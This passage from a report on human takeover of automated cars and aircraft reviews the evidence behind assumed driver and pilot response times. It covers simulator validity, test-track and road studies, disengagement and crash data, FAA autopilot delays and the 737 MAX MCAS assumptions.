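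E. I. Farber raised this objection in 1999 in a published comment on the experiment by de Waard and colleagues. Farber wrote that drivers' response times in a real system would depend on their arousal and attention, and that there was "no rational basis for assuming any relationship" between arousal in the simulator and arousal on a real automated highway.

This is a stronger claim than that simulators overstate drivers' performance, because if there is no relationship, we don't know the direction of the error either. A new machine and a watching experimenter probably keep most people more alert than a familiar commute would. If so, the share of drivers who would fail to take over in everyday use is higher than the half that de Waard and colleagues found.

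Longer sessions are not enough to solve the problem, because people also learn during them. Kreuzmair, Gold and Meyer, in *The Influence of Driver Fatigue on Take-Over Performance in Highly Automated Vehicles*, told 22 people to stay up until midnight, skip their coffee and arrive for a drive that began at 6 a.m. The participants then sat in an automated car on a monotonous night-time highway for up to two and a half hours. An investigator triggered a takeover request each time a driver reached a new level of sleepiness. In the harder of two scenarios, drivers had to change lanes around moving roadworks while another car approached in the lane they needed. Their average takeover times were:

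| Driver's state | Average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Alert | 2.97 s |
| Slightly fatigued | 2.11 s |
| Fatigued | 1.75 s |
| Beginning to fall asleep | 3.17 s |

Drivers took over faster when fatigued than when alert, unless they were falling asleep. Test order is a likelier reason for this than fatigue, because the fatigued takeovers came later. The drivers had made one practice takeover, so the alert test was typically their second takeover and the fatigued test their fourth. By Gold's formula, that extra practice alone would save 0.44 seconds, so fatigue could slow drivers by nearly half a second without showing up in the averages. The difference between alert and fatigued drivers was not statistically significant (*p* = .072), and only four takeovers in this scenario came from people who were falling asleep.

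De Winter and colleagues cite this experiment as an example of the same problem, and suggest that studies of everyday driving may be a better way to learn about fatigue. In a simulator, researchers could avoid the problem by testing each driver only once, with a separate group for each level of tiredness, but that would take several times as many participants.

### A takeover request that always comes

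A takeover request alerts drivers to a failure they might otherwise miss. In Hopkins's experiment, 19 of the drivers also did two drives with a beep and an icon that came 6 seconds before each failure. At unpredictable failures, this warning raised the share who had their hands on the wheel in time from 6% to 100%, and hands reached the wheel 5 seconds sooner on average. Results like these are a fair guide to how drivers would respond in a car that always detects its own limits, but they are close to useless for predicting responses to failures the car doesn't detect.

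De Winter and colleagues point out that the human started three quarters of 159,840 disengagements by self-driving test vehicles in the United States. This suggests that a takeover request often won't come first. It doesn't necessarily mean that three quarters of the failures would have been silent, because trained safety drivers may step in before a problem has fully developed.

They also question whether a car could give as much notice as most experiments assume. At 120 km/h (75 mph), a time budget of 7 seconds requires the car to detect the obstacle from 233 meters away. The required distance is shorter at lower speeds. Hopkins justified 6 seconds of notice at 50 mph partly by citing a Tesla manual, which gave a monitoring range of up to 160 meters. Their other criticism applies at either speed. A car that can reliably detect an obstacle so far ahead should be able to brake for it. The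 simulated car in the experiment by Kreuzmair and colleagues did brake, and it would have stopped before the roadworks if the driver had done nothing.

De Winter and colleagues suspect that so many researchers use a time budget of 5 to 7 seconds because it is convenient. With less time, some participants crash and their data become hard to use, while with much more time, takeover times vary so widely that differences between conditions are hard to detect. This explanation is a guess about motives, and some researchers no doubt chose the same budget to make their results comparable with earlier ones.

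Drivers who are given little time to take over act sooner but drive more roughly. Takeover times measured with short time budgets are therefore too short to apply to a car that gives 20 seconds of notice, and the outcomes can look worse than they would be in that car.

### Volunteers, observers and the absence of danger

Many participants are students or university staff, and most are young. Age had only a minor effect on takeover time in the analysis by Gold, Happee and Bengler, but experience with automation may matter more. Bailey and Scerbo's findings suggest that someone who has never used automation may monitor it more carefully than an owner who has trusted it for months. However, the owner already knows the controls.

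Of the 22 people Kreuzmair and colleagues tested, 19 had already taken part in experiments on highly automated driving, but only six had ever used a system such as adaptive cruise control on the road. The first takeover in a study like this may be far from the participant's first, and researchers who count only the takeovers in their own experiment would not know.

Being watched probably makes people more diligent. Hopkins told participants that poor driving would reduce their bonus, although everyone received the full amount. Kreuzmair's investigator rated each driver's sleepiness every three minutes and asked for the driver's own rating every six, which could have kept some of them awake. Neither experiment compared observed drivers with unobserved ones, so the size of the effect is unknown. The effect may be smaller for cars that also monitor the driver on the road, but the Ford's two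 alerts did not make the San Antonio driver respond in time.

The effect of removing real danger is harder to judge. Participants who can't be hurt may not bother to watch the road, which would make them look worse than they are. They may also swerve or brake without the hesitation they would feel in real traffic. De Winter and colleagues doubt that an ethics board would allow an experiment like Gold's in a real car without extreme precautions, such as obstacles made of balloons. They ask why anyone would sell such a car to the public if the hazard is too dangerous for an experiment. Manufacturers could answer that the hazard would be rare on the road, whereas an experiment creates it deliberately. That answer holds only if failures are rare enough to offset the drivers who don't respond.

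### Why averages mislead

Takeover times are skewed, with a long tail of slow responses, and most crashes come from those slow responses. The average takeover time gives little information about the tail.

Suppose that the time budget is 7 seconds and that drivers need the last 2 seconds to brake or steer clear. Anyone who first acts after more than 5 seconds is too late. If takeover times follow a lognormal distribution with median *m* and spread *σ*, the share of drivers who respond too late is

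1 − Φ((ln 5 − ln *m*) / *σ*)

Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. The following table starts with well-prepared drivers and then changes one thing at a time:

| Drivers | *m* | *σ* | Average takeover time | Fail to act in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well prepared | 2.5 s | 0.45 | 2.8 s | 6% |
| Same median, more spread | 2.5 s | 0.60 | 3.0 s | 12% |
| One second slower than well-prepared drivers | 3.5 s | 0.45 | 3.9 s | 21% |
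| One second slower, and 10% never respond | 3.5 s | 0.45 | 3.9 s | 29% |

On average, the well-prepared drivers act more than two seconds before the limit, but 1 in 16 is still too late. Increasing the spread doubles that share but adds only about 0.2 seconds to the average, a difference that a small experiment could easily miss. In the last row, the average doesn't change because it leaves out the people who never respond.

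*Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) cites an analysis by Dinparastdjadid and others in which some conditions barely changed the typical takeover time but had a comparatively large effect on the slowest responses.

### Repeating a silent failure

Researchers need a lot of data to study the slow responses, and the easiest way to get it is to repeat the failure. Mole and colleagues had 20 staff and students at the University of Leeds supervise a simulated car on a bend. In every 15-second trial, the automation began to steer slightly wrong without an alert, and the driver took over by pulling a paddle behind the wheel. Some faults were almost harmless, while others would have put the car off the road in just over 2 seconds. Each person did 192 trials, half of them while listening for target letters in a stream of speech.

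Because Mole and colleagues tested each driver repeatedly, they could measure how much the same driver varied from one trial to the next. Such variation accounted for about 61% of the total variation in how close drivers came to the edge before taking over, and differences between drivers accounted for about 35%. This suggests that a driver who takes over in time once could be too late another time, so passing a single test is weak evidence that a particular driver is safe.

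Drivers left the road in only 0.25% of trials. Mole and colleagues used their statistical model to predict outcomes for new drivers and other faults. For failures that would take the car to the edge of its lane in 2 seconds, the model predicts that the car leaves the lane 1.3% of the time, or 4.4% if the driver is also doing the listening task.

Mole and colleagues describe their predictions as a best case. The drivers knew that something was about to go wrong, had their hands on the wheel and had almost nothing else to look at. The model therefore includes slow drivers but hardly any inattentive ones. To test how not expecting a failure might affect the outcome, Mole and colleagues added 1 second to the response time, roughly what drivers in the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues gained from having done a takeover before. With that delay, the car left its lane in more than 75% of failures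 in which it stopped turning on a typical rural or motorway bend.

That figure shows how sensitive the prediction is, but it isn't a forecast. The extra second came mainly from experiments with takeover requests and longer time budgets, and might be too much for an urgent fault that drivers can feel in the steering wheel. It might also be too little, because it delays everyone by the same amount, whereas some drivers facing a first failure may not respond at all. To estimate how often drivers leave the lane at a first failure, researchers would need one trial from each of many people, not more repetitions of the same experiment.

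George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, used repetition for a different purpose, to compare two ways of sharing the steering. In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation both apply force to the wheel continuously. In traded control, the automation steers until the driver pushes hard enough to override it. The 24 participants, mostly students and academics, repeatedly overtook slower traffic on a two-way road. In each of eight automated trials, the car steered into the path of a motorcyclist without alerting the driver, making eight failures in about 14 minutes of driving. The instructions included a warning that the automation could cause collisions and that drivers had to intervene.

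Drivers reacted significantly sooner with haptic shared control and came less close to hitting the motorcyclist. Each driver used both modes in random order, so practice should not have favored either one much. But George and colleagues detected the driver's response differently in the two modes, which could explain some of the difference in reaction time.

Repetition could also have made the difference smaller than it would be on the road. With a failure every two minutes or so, even drivers using traded control had a reason to keep their hands ready. After a month without a failure, those drivers might take their hands off the wheel, while drivers using haptic shared control would still be steering. The statistical comparison did not include trial number, so it can't show whether the difference was larger at the first failure.

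### What simulator results can still support

Researchers distinguish between absolute and relative validity. A simulator has absolute validity if it gives the same numbers as the road, such as the same takeover time or miss rate. It has relative validity if differences between conditions go in the same direction as on the road, even when the numbers are wrong. Relative validity is enough for an engineer choosing between two warning sounds, but the success rate *p* in a safety argument requires absolute validity.

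George and colleagues can therefore learn something useful about the two steering modes even if every reaction time they measured is too short. But relative validity is not guaranteed. In the experiment by Ebnali and colleagues, drivers with different introductions to the automation clearly differed at their first takeover but no longer differed significantly at the second. If researchers had averaged over ten takeovers, they might have concluded that the introduction made little difference, even though it mattered most at the first takeover.

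A comparison can also mislead when one option works better in the simulator than it could in a real car. Hopkins gave the other 17 drivers a continuous display of how reliable the automation was. At predictable failures, the display led drivers to take over 1.8 seconds sooner than the takeover request did. But the displayed reliability started to fall more than 20 seconds before each failure, and whenever it fell, a failure followed. Hopkins acknowledges that this made the comparison unfair. A real display would sometimes give false alarms, and drivers might learn to ignore it.

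Longer time budgets could make slow responses less dangerous. If the invented drivers who are one second slower had 20 seconds instead of 7 and responded as quickly as before, the share who act too late would fall from 21% to about 1 in 7,000. But people respond more slowly when they have more time. Extending Gold's formula to 20 seconds, well beyond most of the data, would put the share at roughly 1 in 20. Mole and colleagues found a similar trade-off for silent failures. For each extra second before the car would leave the road, drivers responded 0.64 seconds later, so they gained only 0.36 seconds of safety margin.

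A longer time budget does not help the 10% of drivers who never respond, unless the car repeats its request or safely stops itself. When the automation fails silently, the designer cannot choose the time budget.

Simulators can also make drivers look worse than they are. The drivers in Mole and colleagues' study could not feel the car begin to drift or hear the engine and tires, which might have helped them notice the fault sooner. George's participants wore a virtual-reality headset and had no control over the brakes. Drivers who are still getting used to a simulator's steering wheel may also handle it more clumsily than their own. These handicaps could offset some of the benefit of being forewarned, but nobody can tell how much without comparable measurements from real cars.

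## Test tracks, public roads and crash records

Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017), in *Transition to Manual*, found that drivers resumed control faster on real roads than in a simulator. This is the opposite of what we would expect if simulators made drivers seem quicker than they are. The study compared 26 people in a simulator with 12 others who drove a Tesla Model S on English motorways with Autopilot on. Every 30 to 45 seconds, a display and a recorded voice prompted the driver to resume control or hand it back to the automation. Each person made about 12 takeovers in 20 minutes.

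| | Simulator | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to resume control | 4.56 s | 3.08 s |
| Slowest time to resume control | 25.75 s | 15.41 s |
| Median time to hand control to the automation | 4.20 s | 3.18 s |

The two groups also differed in how they took control and in their experience. In the simulator, drivers had to press a button on a touchscreen in the center console, while the Tesla drivers could brake, steer or push a lever. The Tesla drivers had all taken extra driver training and had used driver assistance before, and none of the simulator drivers had. Eriksson and colleagues acknowledge these differences but attribute most of the gap to the driving environment, partly because earlier studies of in-car tasks had also found faster responses on the road.

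Whatever the cause, the result has little bearing on first failures. No takeover was urgent, and the researchers told drivers to respond only when they felt it was safe. They also made the requests frequent partly to reduce novelty effects, which would include a first-failure effect.

Eriksson and colleagues also reported a correlation of *r* = 0.97 between takeover times in the simulator and on the road, and took it as strong evidence of relative validity. But nobody took part in both halves of the experiment. The researchers matched each Tesla driver with a similar simulator driver, pooled the times for each setting, sorted them from fastest to slowest, and correlated the two sorted lists. Any two lists sorted this way rise together, so the high correlation means only that the times were spread out similarly, with a few very slow responses in each setting.

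In this experiment, only the comparison between resuming control and handing it over bears directly on relative validity. Simulator drivers took 0.36 seconds longer to resume control than to hand it over, but road drivers took 0.10 seconds less. Because these differences are small and the controls were dissimilar, they are only weak evidence against relative validity, and the correlation is only weak evidence for it.

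### Early takeover requests on a test track

On a test track, researchers can put a real car in front of a real obstacle without much danger to anyone. Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022), in *It’s about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses*, had 48 Volvo employees follow another car around a track near Gothenburg, Sweden. After 30 minutes, the car ahead changed lanes and revealed a stationary balloon car about 3 seconds away. There were three groups:

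- 15 people used adaptive cruise control, which kept their distance from the car ahead but left the steering to them. They got no warning.
- 17 people used automated driving and received a takeover request 9 seconds before they would reach the balloon car.
- 16 people used automated driving and received the request 18 seconds before.

Participants in the two automated groups believed that the car was driving itself, but a hidden driver in the back seat was controlling it. Many were using a phone or tablet when the takeover request came. To take over, they had to hold down two buttons on the steering wheel.

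No driver hit the balloon car, and all had taken back control before it came into view. They took an average of 4.4 seconds to switch off the automation after the later request and 5.0 seconds after the earlier one. Average peak acceleration after automation was at most 1.2 times as high as with adaptive cruise control. In the simulator experiment by Gold and colleagues, peak acceleration after automation was two to three times as high as in manual driving.

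Drivers may have driven more gently on the track because the car was real, but the timing of the request and the speed also differed. In Gold's experiment, the request sounded as the crash came into view, so drivers had to put down their task and find the wheel, while someone driving by hand could have steered at once. On the track, the request came well before the hazard appeared, so drivers had already put down their task and found the wheel. They were also going at 70 km/h (43 mph) instead of up to 120. To find out whether the simulator exaggerated the problem, researchers would have to run the same scenario with the same timing in the simulator and on the track.

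A second track experiment leaves the same question open. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2022), in *Automation Aftereffects*, had 17 people drive through a mock road-work zone marked with cones, first by hand and then after about 5 and 14 minutes of automation. Nobody hit a cone. Participants began steering slightly earlier after automation than when driving by hand. Their average peak sideways acceleration was only 15% higher after the short period of automation and 23% higher after the long one.

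These drivers had practiced with the cones before the measurements began, and their takeover requests also came several seconds before the cones appeared. Pipkorn and colleagues say they can't tell whether the realistic setting or the timing caused the small after-effects.

None of the 33 people who responded to a takeover request in the balloon-car experiment crashed, but with so few people, the 95% confidence interval for the crash rate still extends to about 11%. Three of the drivers needed 10 seconds or more to switch off the automation. Two of them fumbled with the buttons, and the third had both feet up on the seat and was using a phone and a notebook. All three happened to have 18 seconds' notice. Pipkorn and colleagues think that with 9 seconds, the three would probably have responded too late or even crashed.

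Before this first hazard with the system, the participants had also practiced taking over by switching the automation on and off several times, and they knew that a request could come at any moment.

### The same obstacle without a request

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) had already tested partial automation in almost the same scenario. After half an hour of nearly perfect automated steering and speed control, the car ahead changed lanes to reveal either a balloon car or a garbage bag. The participants' car neither braked nor warned them. Of the 76 drivers who faced this, 21 hit the object while looking at it.

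| Type of automation | Takeover request | Drivers who hit the object |
|---|---|---|
| Partial automation | None | 21 of 76 (28%) |
| Adaptive cruise control | None | 0 of 15 |
| Automated driving | 9 s before the object | 0 of 17 |
| Automated driving | 18 s before the object | 0 of 16 |

A lack of instructions can't explain the crashes. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) gives a fuller account of what the drivers were told. Sixteen of the 76 received written instructions, and the other 60 had classroom training. The researchers told them to supervise the car continuously and gave examples of things it could not handle, including objects in the lane. During the drive, anyone who looked away too long or too often got a reminder. The instructions may have prevented some crashes, but they did not prepare every driver to act.

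The object was not hard to see. Drivers could first see it from the top of a rise, when it was about 11 seconds ahead. The lead car then hid it until about 3 seconds before impact. Of the drivers who crashed, 95% said afterwards that they had expected the car to deal with it. Some never put their hands on the wheel. Crash rates were similar whether or not drivers were required to keep their hands there.

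This failure is more troubling than looking at a phone, because a car that checks only where the driver is looking would not detect it. It resembles the "looking-but-not-seeing" of some engineering students in Manzey and colleagues' experiment.

The drivers with adaptive cruise control had no takeover request either, yet all 15 avoided the balloon car. The difference between 0 of 15 and 21 of 76 drivers crashing is unlikely to be due to chance (an exact test gives *p* ≈ 0.02), although the groups come from separate experiments. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that people who are already steering don't expect the car to steer around an obstacle for them. If so, partial automation is risky partly because people who see the car steer expect it to avoid obstacles too.

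Only drivers who reported high trust in the automation crashed. However, they rated their trust after the event, and drivers who had just hit a balloon car might have explained the crash by saying they had trusted the car to stop. The ratings are therefore weaker evidence that trust caused the crashes than ratings collected beforehand would be.

Each driver faced only one such obstacle, so the experiment doesn't establish a first-failure effect. Its result is consistent with the finding from the simulator experiment by de Waard and colleagues that many people fail to act in time at a silent failure, even when they know that the automation has limits. The crash rate on the track can't be used to judge whether drivers performed better in that simulator than they would in a real car, because the two experiments used different failures.

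The track participants also knew they were in a study, and it is hard to say which way this changed the results. It may have made them more watchful than they would be on a commute. But a researcher and a safety driver sat behind them, and some may have assumed that nobody would let them crash. All the participants worked for Volvo and may have trusted its cars more than most drivers would. They had also spent only 30 minutes with the automation.

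### Takeovers in real traffic

For ethical reasons, researchers can't stage a hazard like this on a public road, but they can ask people to take over when nothing is wrong. *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Pipkorn, 2022) reports an experiment in which 30 Volvo employees drove for an hour in ordinary traffic, again with a hidden driver acting as the automation. Each received four takeover requests after about five or six minutes of automation. All of them took over within 10 seconds every time.

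The drivers' attention took longer to return. They looked first at the instrument panel, where the request appeared, after 72% of the requests. A few (5%) switched off the automation without first looking at the road ahead. Drivers took up to 15 seconds to watch the road as much as they did when driving by hand. Judged by takeover time, these drivers would be back in control well before they were fully aware of the traffic.

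Experience mattered less here than in the simulator studies, in which the second takeover was usually clearly faster than the first. One possible reason is that drivers learn little from a request when there is no hazard. Drivers' responses were more strongly associated with where they were looking when the request came than with how many requests they had already received. Those looking at a phone or another task were slower at every step.

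The road experiment is a reasonable guide to how people respond to routine requests in a Level 3 car, at least while they know researchers are watching. We can't use it to estimate how often such a car would fail to make a request, because a person was driving. Data from customers' Level 3 cars would be more useful if they covered every request, including unanswered ones, and recorded how many requests each driver had received before.

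### Why test drivers differ from customers

Companies that test self-driving cars in California must report disengagements, occasions when the car leaves automated mode. Boggs, Arvin and Khattak (2020), in *Exploring the who, what, when, where, and why of automated vehicle disengagements*, collected 159,840 of these from 3.67 million miles of driving. According to de Winter and colleagues, a human started three quarters of these disengagements.

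Boggs and colleagues calculated the three-quarters share from only 5,731 disengagements, less than 4% of the total. About 147,000 of the reports came from two companies that described every human-initiated disengagement as "operator takeover", according to Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024) in *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*. Boggs and colleagues excluded those reports, along with planned tests and several other categories. Khan and colleagues found a higher share, averaging 86%, in the reports for 2022 and 2023.

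Khan and colleagues note that some of these drivers stepped in only out of caution. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes earlier research in which test drivers started 80% of disengagements, either because a maneuver made them uncomfortable or because they did not trust the car enough to wait. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) cites simulations by Google's self-driving car project, now Waymo, suggesting that only about 1 in 5 of its reported manual disengagements would have ended in a collision if the driver had not intervened.

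The reports also can't provide a miss rate, because every disengagement that a human starts is a case in which the human acted. If the car makes a mistake that the driver doesn't notice and that has no consequences, there is no disengagement to report.

Even a perfect set of reports would be a poor guide to how customers respond, because test drivers are paid to watch the car and aren't free to answer email. According to Eriksson and colleagues, Google reported that its professional test drivers took an average of 0.84 seconds to respond to 272 failures on public roads. The same paper gives an average of 2.96 seconds for people responding to takeover requests in experiments on Level 3 automation. The test drivers were probably already watching the road with their hands near the wheel.

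Test drivers also have much more reason to expect trouble. In the data Boggs and colleagues collected, disengagements averaged one every 23 miles. Two companies account for most of them, and the better systems disengaged far less often. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* gives the lowest rate in 2019 as 76 per million miles, or about one every 13,000 miles. The San Antonio driver had covered nearly that distance in his Ford, but a full-time test driver could cover it in a few months, in a prototype whose software keeps changing. A test driver will therefore soon experience a first failure, while many customers may drive for years without one.

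Logs from customers' own cars would avoid this problem, but they would also include disengagements that weren't responses to a failure. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, based on interviews with Tesla users, one driver described switching Autopilot off by accident while trying to show the car that their hands were on the wheel. Others said that the system had shut itself off because they weren't paying attention. An analyst who counted every disengagement as a response to a failure would overestimate how well customers take over.

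### What crash records leave out

Crash records describe people who were not taking part in a study. In the two BlueCruise crashes that the NTSB investigated, the stopped cars were in view for about 12 seconds in one and about 5 seconds in the other. Average takeover times in simulators are mostly shorter than both, but neither driver responded in time.

Pipkorn notes that lack of driver engagement, such as long periods with hands off the wheel, was also a common factor in earlier NTSB investigations of crashes with driver assistance. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes a December 2022 crash in which a car with Level 2 automation hit an engineering vehicle in a construction zone on a straight, lit urban expressway. Cones and signs marked the zone and nothing blocked the view, but the car gave no warning before the collision. The paper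 attributes the crash partly to the driver's overreliance on the automation.

These cases show that some drivers fail to act even with a hazard in plain view, as happened on the Volvo track. They don't show how common this is, because investigators rarely hear about the drivers who braked in time. In the safety argument's terms, crash records can at best give the rate of unhandled failures, *r* × (1 − *p*), without saying what *r* and *p* are. Suppose that a fleet has one such crash per 10 million miles. The same record fits very different drivers:

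| Miles between automation failures | Failures per crash | Share that drivers handle (*p*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 99.99% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 99% |
| 5 million | 2 | 50% |

For a car already on the road, the crash rate may be all that matters. But it isn't a safe estimate for a new model or a software update. If the update makes failures rarer, drivers may come to expect them less, and *p* could fall as *r* improves.

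Even the crash rate is hard to estimate, because it requires knowing how far people drove with the automation on. *Real-World Use of Automated Driving Systems and Their Consequences* (2020) examined a year of recordings from 50 people who drove their own partially automated cars. Of 235 safety-critical events, 47 (20%) involved use of the automation. Events would have been more than twice as frequent with the automation as without it if people had it on for 10% of their driving, but less than half as frequent if they had it on for 40%. Even if that share were known, the comparison could be misleading, because people may have used the automation mostly on highways, where the risks are different.

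Manufacturers know their own fleets' mileage, but they generally report crash rates using their own measures and limited source data. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, argues that nobody can meaningfully compare these rates with those of ordinary vehicles without consistent definitions of crashes and exposure (how much people use the cars).

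Crash records are even weaker evidence about first failures. To know whether a crash was the driver's first failure, investigators would need a record of any earlier failures, including those the car did not detect and the driver did not notice.

A complete history would not settle the matter on its own either. With the invented figures from the start of this report, 86% of failures on the road are a driver's first. If drivers handled all failures equally well, about 86% of the resulting crashes would happen at first failures. If they succeeded at 70% of first failures and 98% of later ones, the share would be about 99%. An investigator who found that nearly every crash happened at a first failure would have to rule out the simpler explanation that most drivers never have a second failure.

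## Takeover assumptions in certification

Regulators have to approve an aircraft or a car before crash records can show how well people take over, so somebody has to assume a response. For airliner autopilots, US guidance set fixed pilot response delays of one or three seconds. For the 737 MAX, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognize a fault readily and correct it at once. The main UN regulation on Level 3 cars gives the driver at least 10 seconds to take over, after which the car stops itself. All of these assumptions are hard to trace to an experiment.

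### Fixed delays for autopilot faults

Under US rules, an airliner's autopilot must not put hazardous loads on the aircraft or take it hazardously off its path, even when it malfunctions. This requirement includes the assumption that the pilot begins to correct the problem "within a reasonable period of time" (eCFR). The rule leaves it to guidance to put a number on that period.

The FAA's *Automatic Pilot Systems Approval* (1965) did so by describing a flight test. Engineers feed a fault into the autopilot, and the pilot notices it but deliberately waits before doing anything. The aircraft passes if the fault and the recovery don't overload it, make it fly too fast or put it in a dangerous position. The wait depends on the phase of flight:

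| Phase of flight | Wait after the pilot recognizes the fault |
|---|---|
| Climb, cruise and descent | 3 s |
| Turns and other maneuvers | 1 s |
| Instrument approach, down to 80% of the minimum decision altitude | 1 s |
| Below that, down to the lowest altitude for autopilot use | None |

The delay is a margin rather than a prediction of reaction time, so a test pilot who could react in half a second must still wait the full three seconds. The 1965 guidance also made the test more demanding by starting the delay later. Earlier programs had timed the delay from when an accelerometer or other test instrument registered the aircraft's response. Pilots in service have no such instrument, so the FAA timed it from when the pilot recognized the failure.

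The reason given for the three-second delay is that earlier certification programs had accepted it. The guidance adds that operating procedures require at least one pilot to monitor the autopilot at all times, but it cites no experiment. In a 1968 revision, the FAA again called both delays reasonable, provided they were measured from recognition.

That proviso matters especially for first failures, because low expectancy may delay recognition more than any other part of the response, or prevent it. In the simulator data that Gore and colleagues pooled, pilots took an average of about 14 seconds to respond to less critical events such as autopilot malfunctions. If 3 of those seconds were reaction time, pilots spent the other 11 noticing the problem and working out what was wrong, and the fixed delay doesn't cover that time. The flight test includes some recognition time, but only the test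 pilot's. For approaches, the guidance allows the pilot to know the purpose of the flight, though not when the fault will come. The fault is then an announced event with uncertain timing, and the uncertainty does little to surprise a pilot who is expecting a fault.

The current guidance, the FAA's *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), treats recognition and reaction as separate steps. It also warns that a "slowover", in which the autopilot gradually drifts from the correct value, may take a while to recognize. If a manufacturer relies on the crew to limit the effects of a failure, its safety assessment should identify the assumed response and the information that would prompt it. The FAA recommends discussing early whether any of these assumptions need testing.

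This makes the assumption visible, which is better than giving only a number. Failures with a projected probability below 1 in 10 million flight hours still need no flight test, however severe their effects. That is understandable, since nobody can flight-test everything, but it means that the failures crews have least reason to expect are the most likely to be assessed by analysis or in a simulator.

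### How a pilot's response became a hazard rating

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up when the wing met the air at a steep angle. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail, to bring the nose down. MCAS was active only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and it relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor at a time. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later.

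NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how Boeing assessed the risk of MCAS activating when it shouldn't. Boeing rated the hazard "major", which is below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The rating covered effects such as a heavier workload or reduced control, and such a failure had to be remote, but not as rare as a catastrophic one. In March 2016, after Boeing decided to revise MCAS for low-speed flight, pilots evaluated the hazard again in a motion simulator, and the rating stayed the same.

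The rating depended on what the pilots would do. Boeing told NTSB that it had assumed, among other things, that:

- pilots would readily recognize the unintended movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without a special procedure
- they would act immediately to relieve the extra force on the control column
- they would follow the procedures they had memorized for such a failure.

Boeing used the same assumptions for flight controls on all its models, and they were consistent with federal regulations and FAA guidance. The word "immediate" comes from a flight-test guide. In a passage about how long a pilot should have to hold a force on the controls, the guide states that "it is assumed" the pilot will act immediately to remove the force. This is not a finding about how quickly crews recognize a fault, and NTSB mentions no experiment behind the assumption.

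In the safety argument's terms, Boeing never had to write down a value for *p*. The assumption entered through the severity rating, which then determined how often the failure could be allowed to happen. By the usual convention in airliner certification, a major failure may occur up to about once in 100,000 flight hours, while a catastrophic one should be rarer than about once in a billion. Suppose that a failure is catastrophic unless the crew responds correctly. Allowing it at the major rate then meets the catastrophic target only if

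1 − *p* ≤ 10⁻⁹ / 10⁻⁵ = 1/10,000

So crews could mishandle at most 1 failure in 10,000. Showing this by experiment with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 first encounters without a mistake. No simulator program could run nearly that many, so the rating had to be based mostly on judgment.

### What the simulator left out

Boeing did test the assumptions in an engineering simulator. Its staff made the stabilizer move as far and as fast as MCAS could move it, and pilots assessed the result. But they triggered the movement directly, without simulating a cause. A faulty angle-of-attack sensor, which is what set off MCAS on both accident flights, also feeds other systems, and those systems produce their own alerts:

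| What the pilots faced | Simulator tests | Accident flights |
|---|---|---|
| Stabilizer pushing the nose down | Yes | Yes |
| Extra force on the control column | Yes | Yes |
| Stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall | No | Yes |
| Alert that the two airspeed readings disagree | No | Yes |
| Alert that the two altitude readings disagree | No | Yes |

Boeing said that it wanted to assess pilots' response to the stabilizer movement, whatever its cause. This is a sensible way to isolate one variable, and takeover researchers who leave other traffic out of a simulator do much the same. But the pilots in the tests had an easier problem to diagnose, because only the stabilizer was behaving oddly. The accident crews also had to make sense of several warnings, some of which pointed to a stall or bad airspeed data. Nothing in the NTSB's account indicates that the tests repeated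 the movement the way MCAS did.

The NTSB doesn't report how many pilots took part or what Boeing told them beforehand. They were in the simulator to assess hazards, so they probably expected something to go wrong, even if nobody told them what or when. Experiments with surprised pilots suggest that this expectation alone would have made them respond faster.

### Three crews

On October 28, 2018, the day before the first accident, a Lion Air crew experienced the fault and survived. After several automatic nose-down movements, the captain cut off electrical power to the stabilizer. When he restored it, the problem came back almost immediately, so he cut it off again. The crew trimmed the aircraft by hand for the rest of the flight.

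The next crew took over the same aircraft with the same fault. The stick shaker went off as the nose lifted for takeoff, and the pilots had to ask air traffic control for their altitude and speed. Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The pilots countered it with the trim switches, but about five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again. Later in the flight it did so more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots fully countered nearly all of these movements, but not the last few. All 189 people on board died.

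In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight had the same kind of fault, with a much larger sensor error. MCAS moved the stabilizer for nine seconds. About three seconds after it stopped, the captain began to counter the movement, but only partly. MCAS then moved the stabilizer again. The crew discussed the cutoff switches and apparently used them, at least 17 seconds after the first movement had begun. The aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to hold it level. The flight data show brief electric trim inputs half a minute before impact, which suggests that someone had turned the power back on. MCAS activated once more, and the aircraft dived and crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

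The aircraft in the first accident had shown the fault a day earlier with a different crew. Failure records kept by aircraft or by fleet would therefore count the fatal failure as the second, although it was the first for the crew handling it.

The Ethiopian crew might have had more warning than the Lion Air crew. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered a flight manual addition that described the repeated nose-down movements and told pilots to cut off power to the stabilizer trim and leave it off. The NTSB does not say how familiar the Ethiopian crew was with this addition. If they knew it well, the written warning was enough for them to remember the right switches, but not enough for them to get the aircraft back in trim before using them.

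None of this proves a first-failure effect, because no crew faced the fault on a second flight. The NTSB also emphasizes other factors, namely the number of alerts and the lack of help in deciding which to deal with first. One safe landing and two crashes also can't be used to estimate *p*, because the crashes prompted the investigation. The firmest conclusion is that all three crews, including the one that landed, responded differently from what Boeing had assumed. Boeing's rating presumed that pilots would readily recognize the problem, but the crew that landed went through several activations before using the switches.

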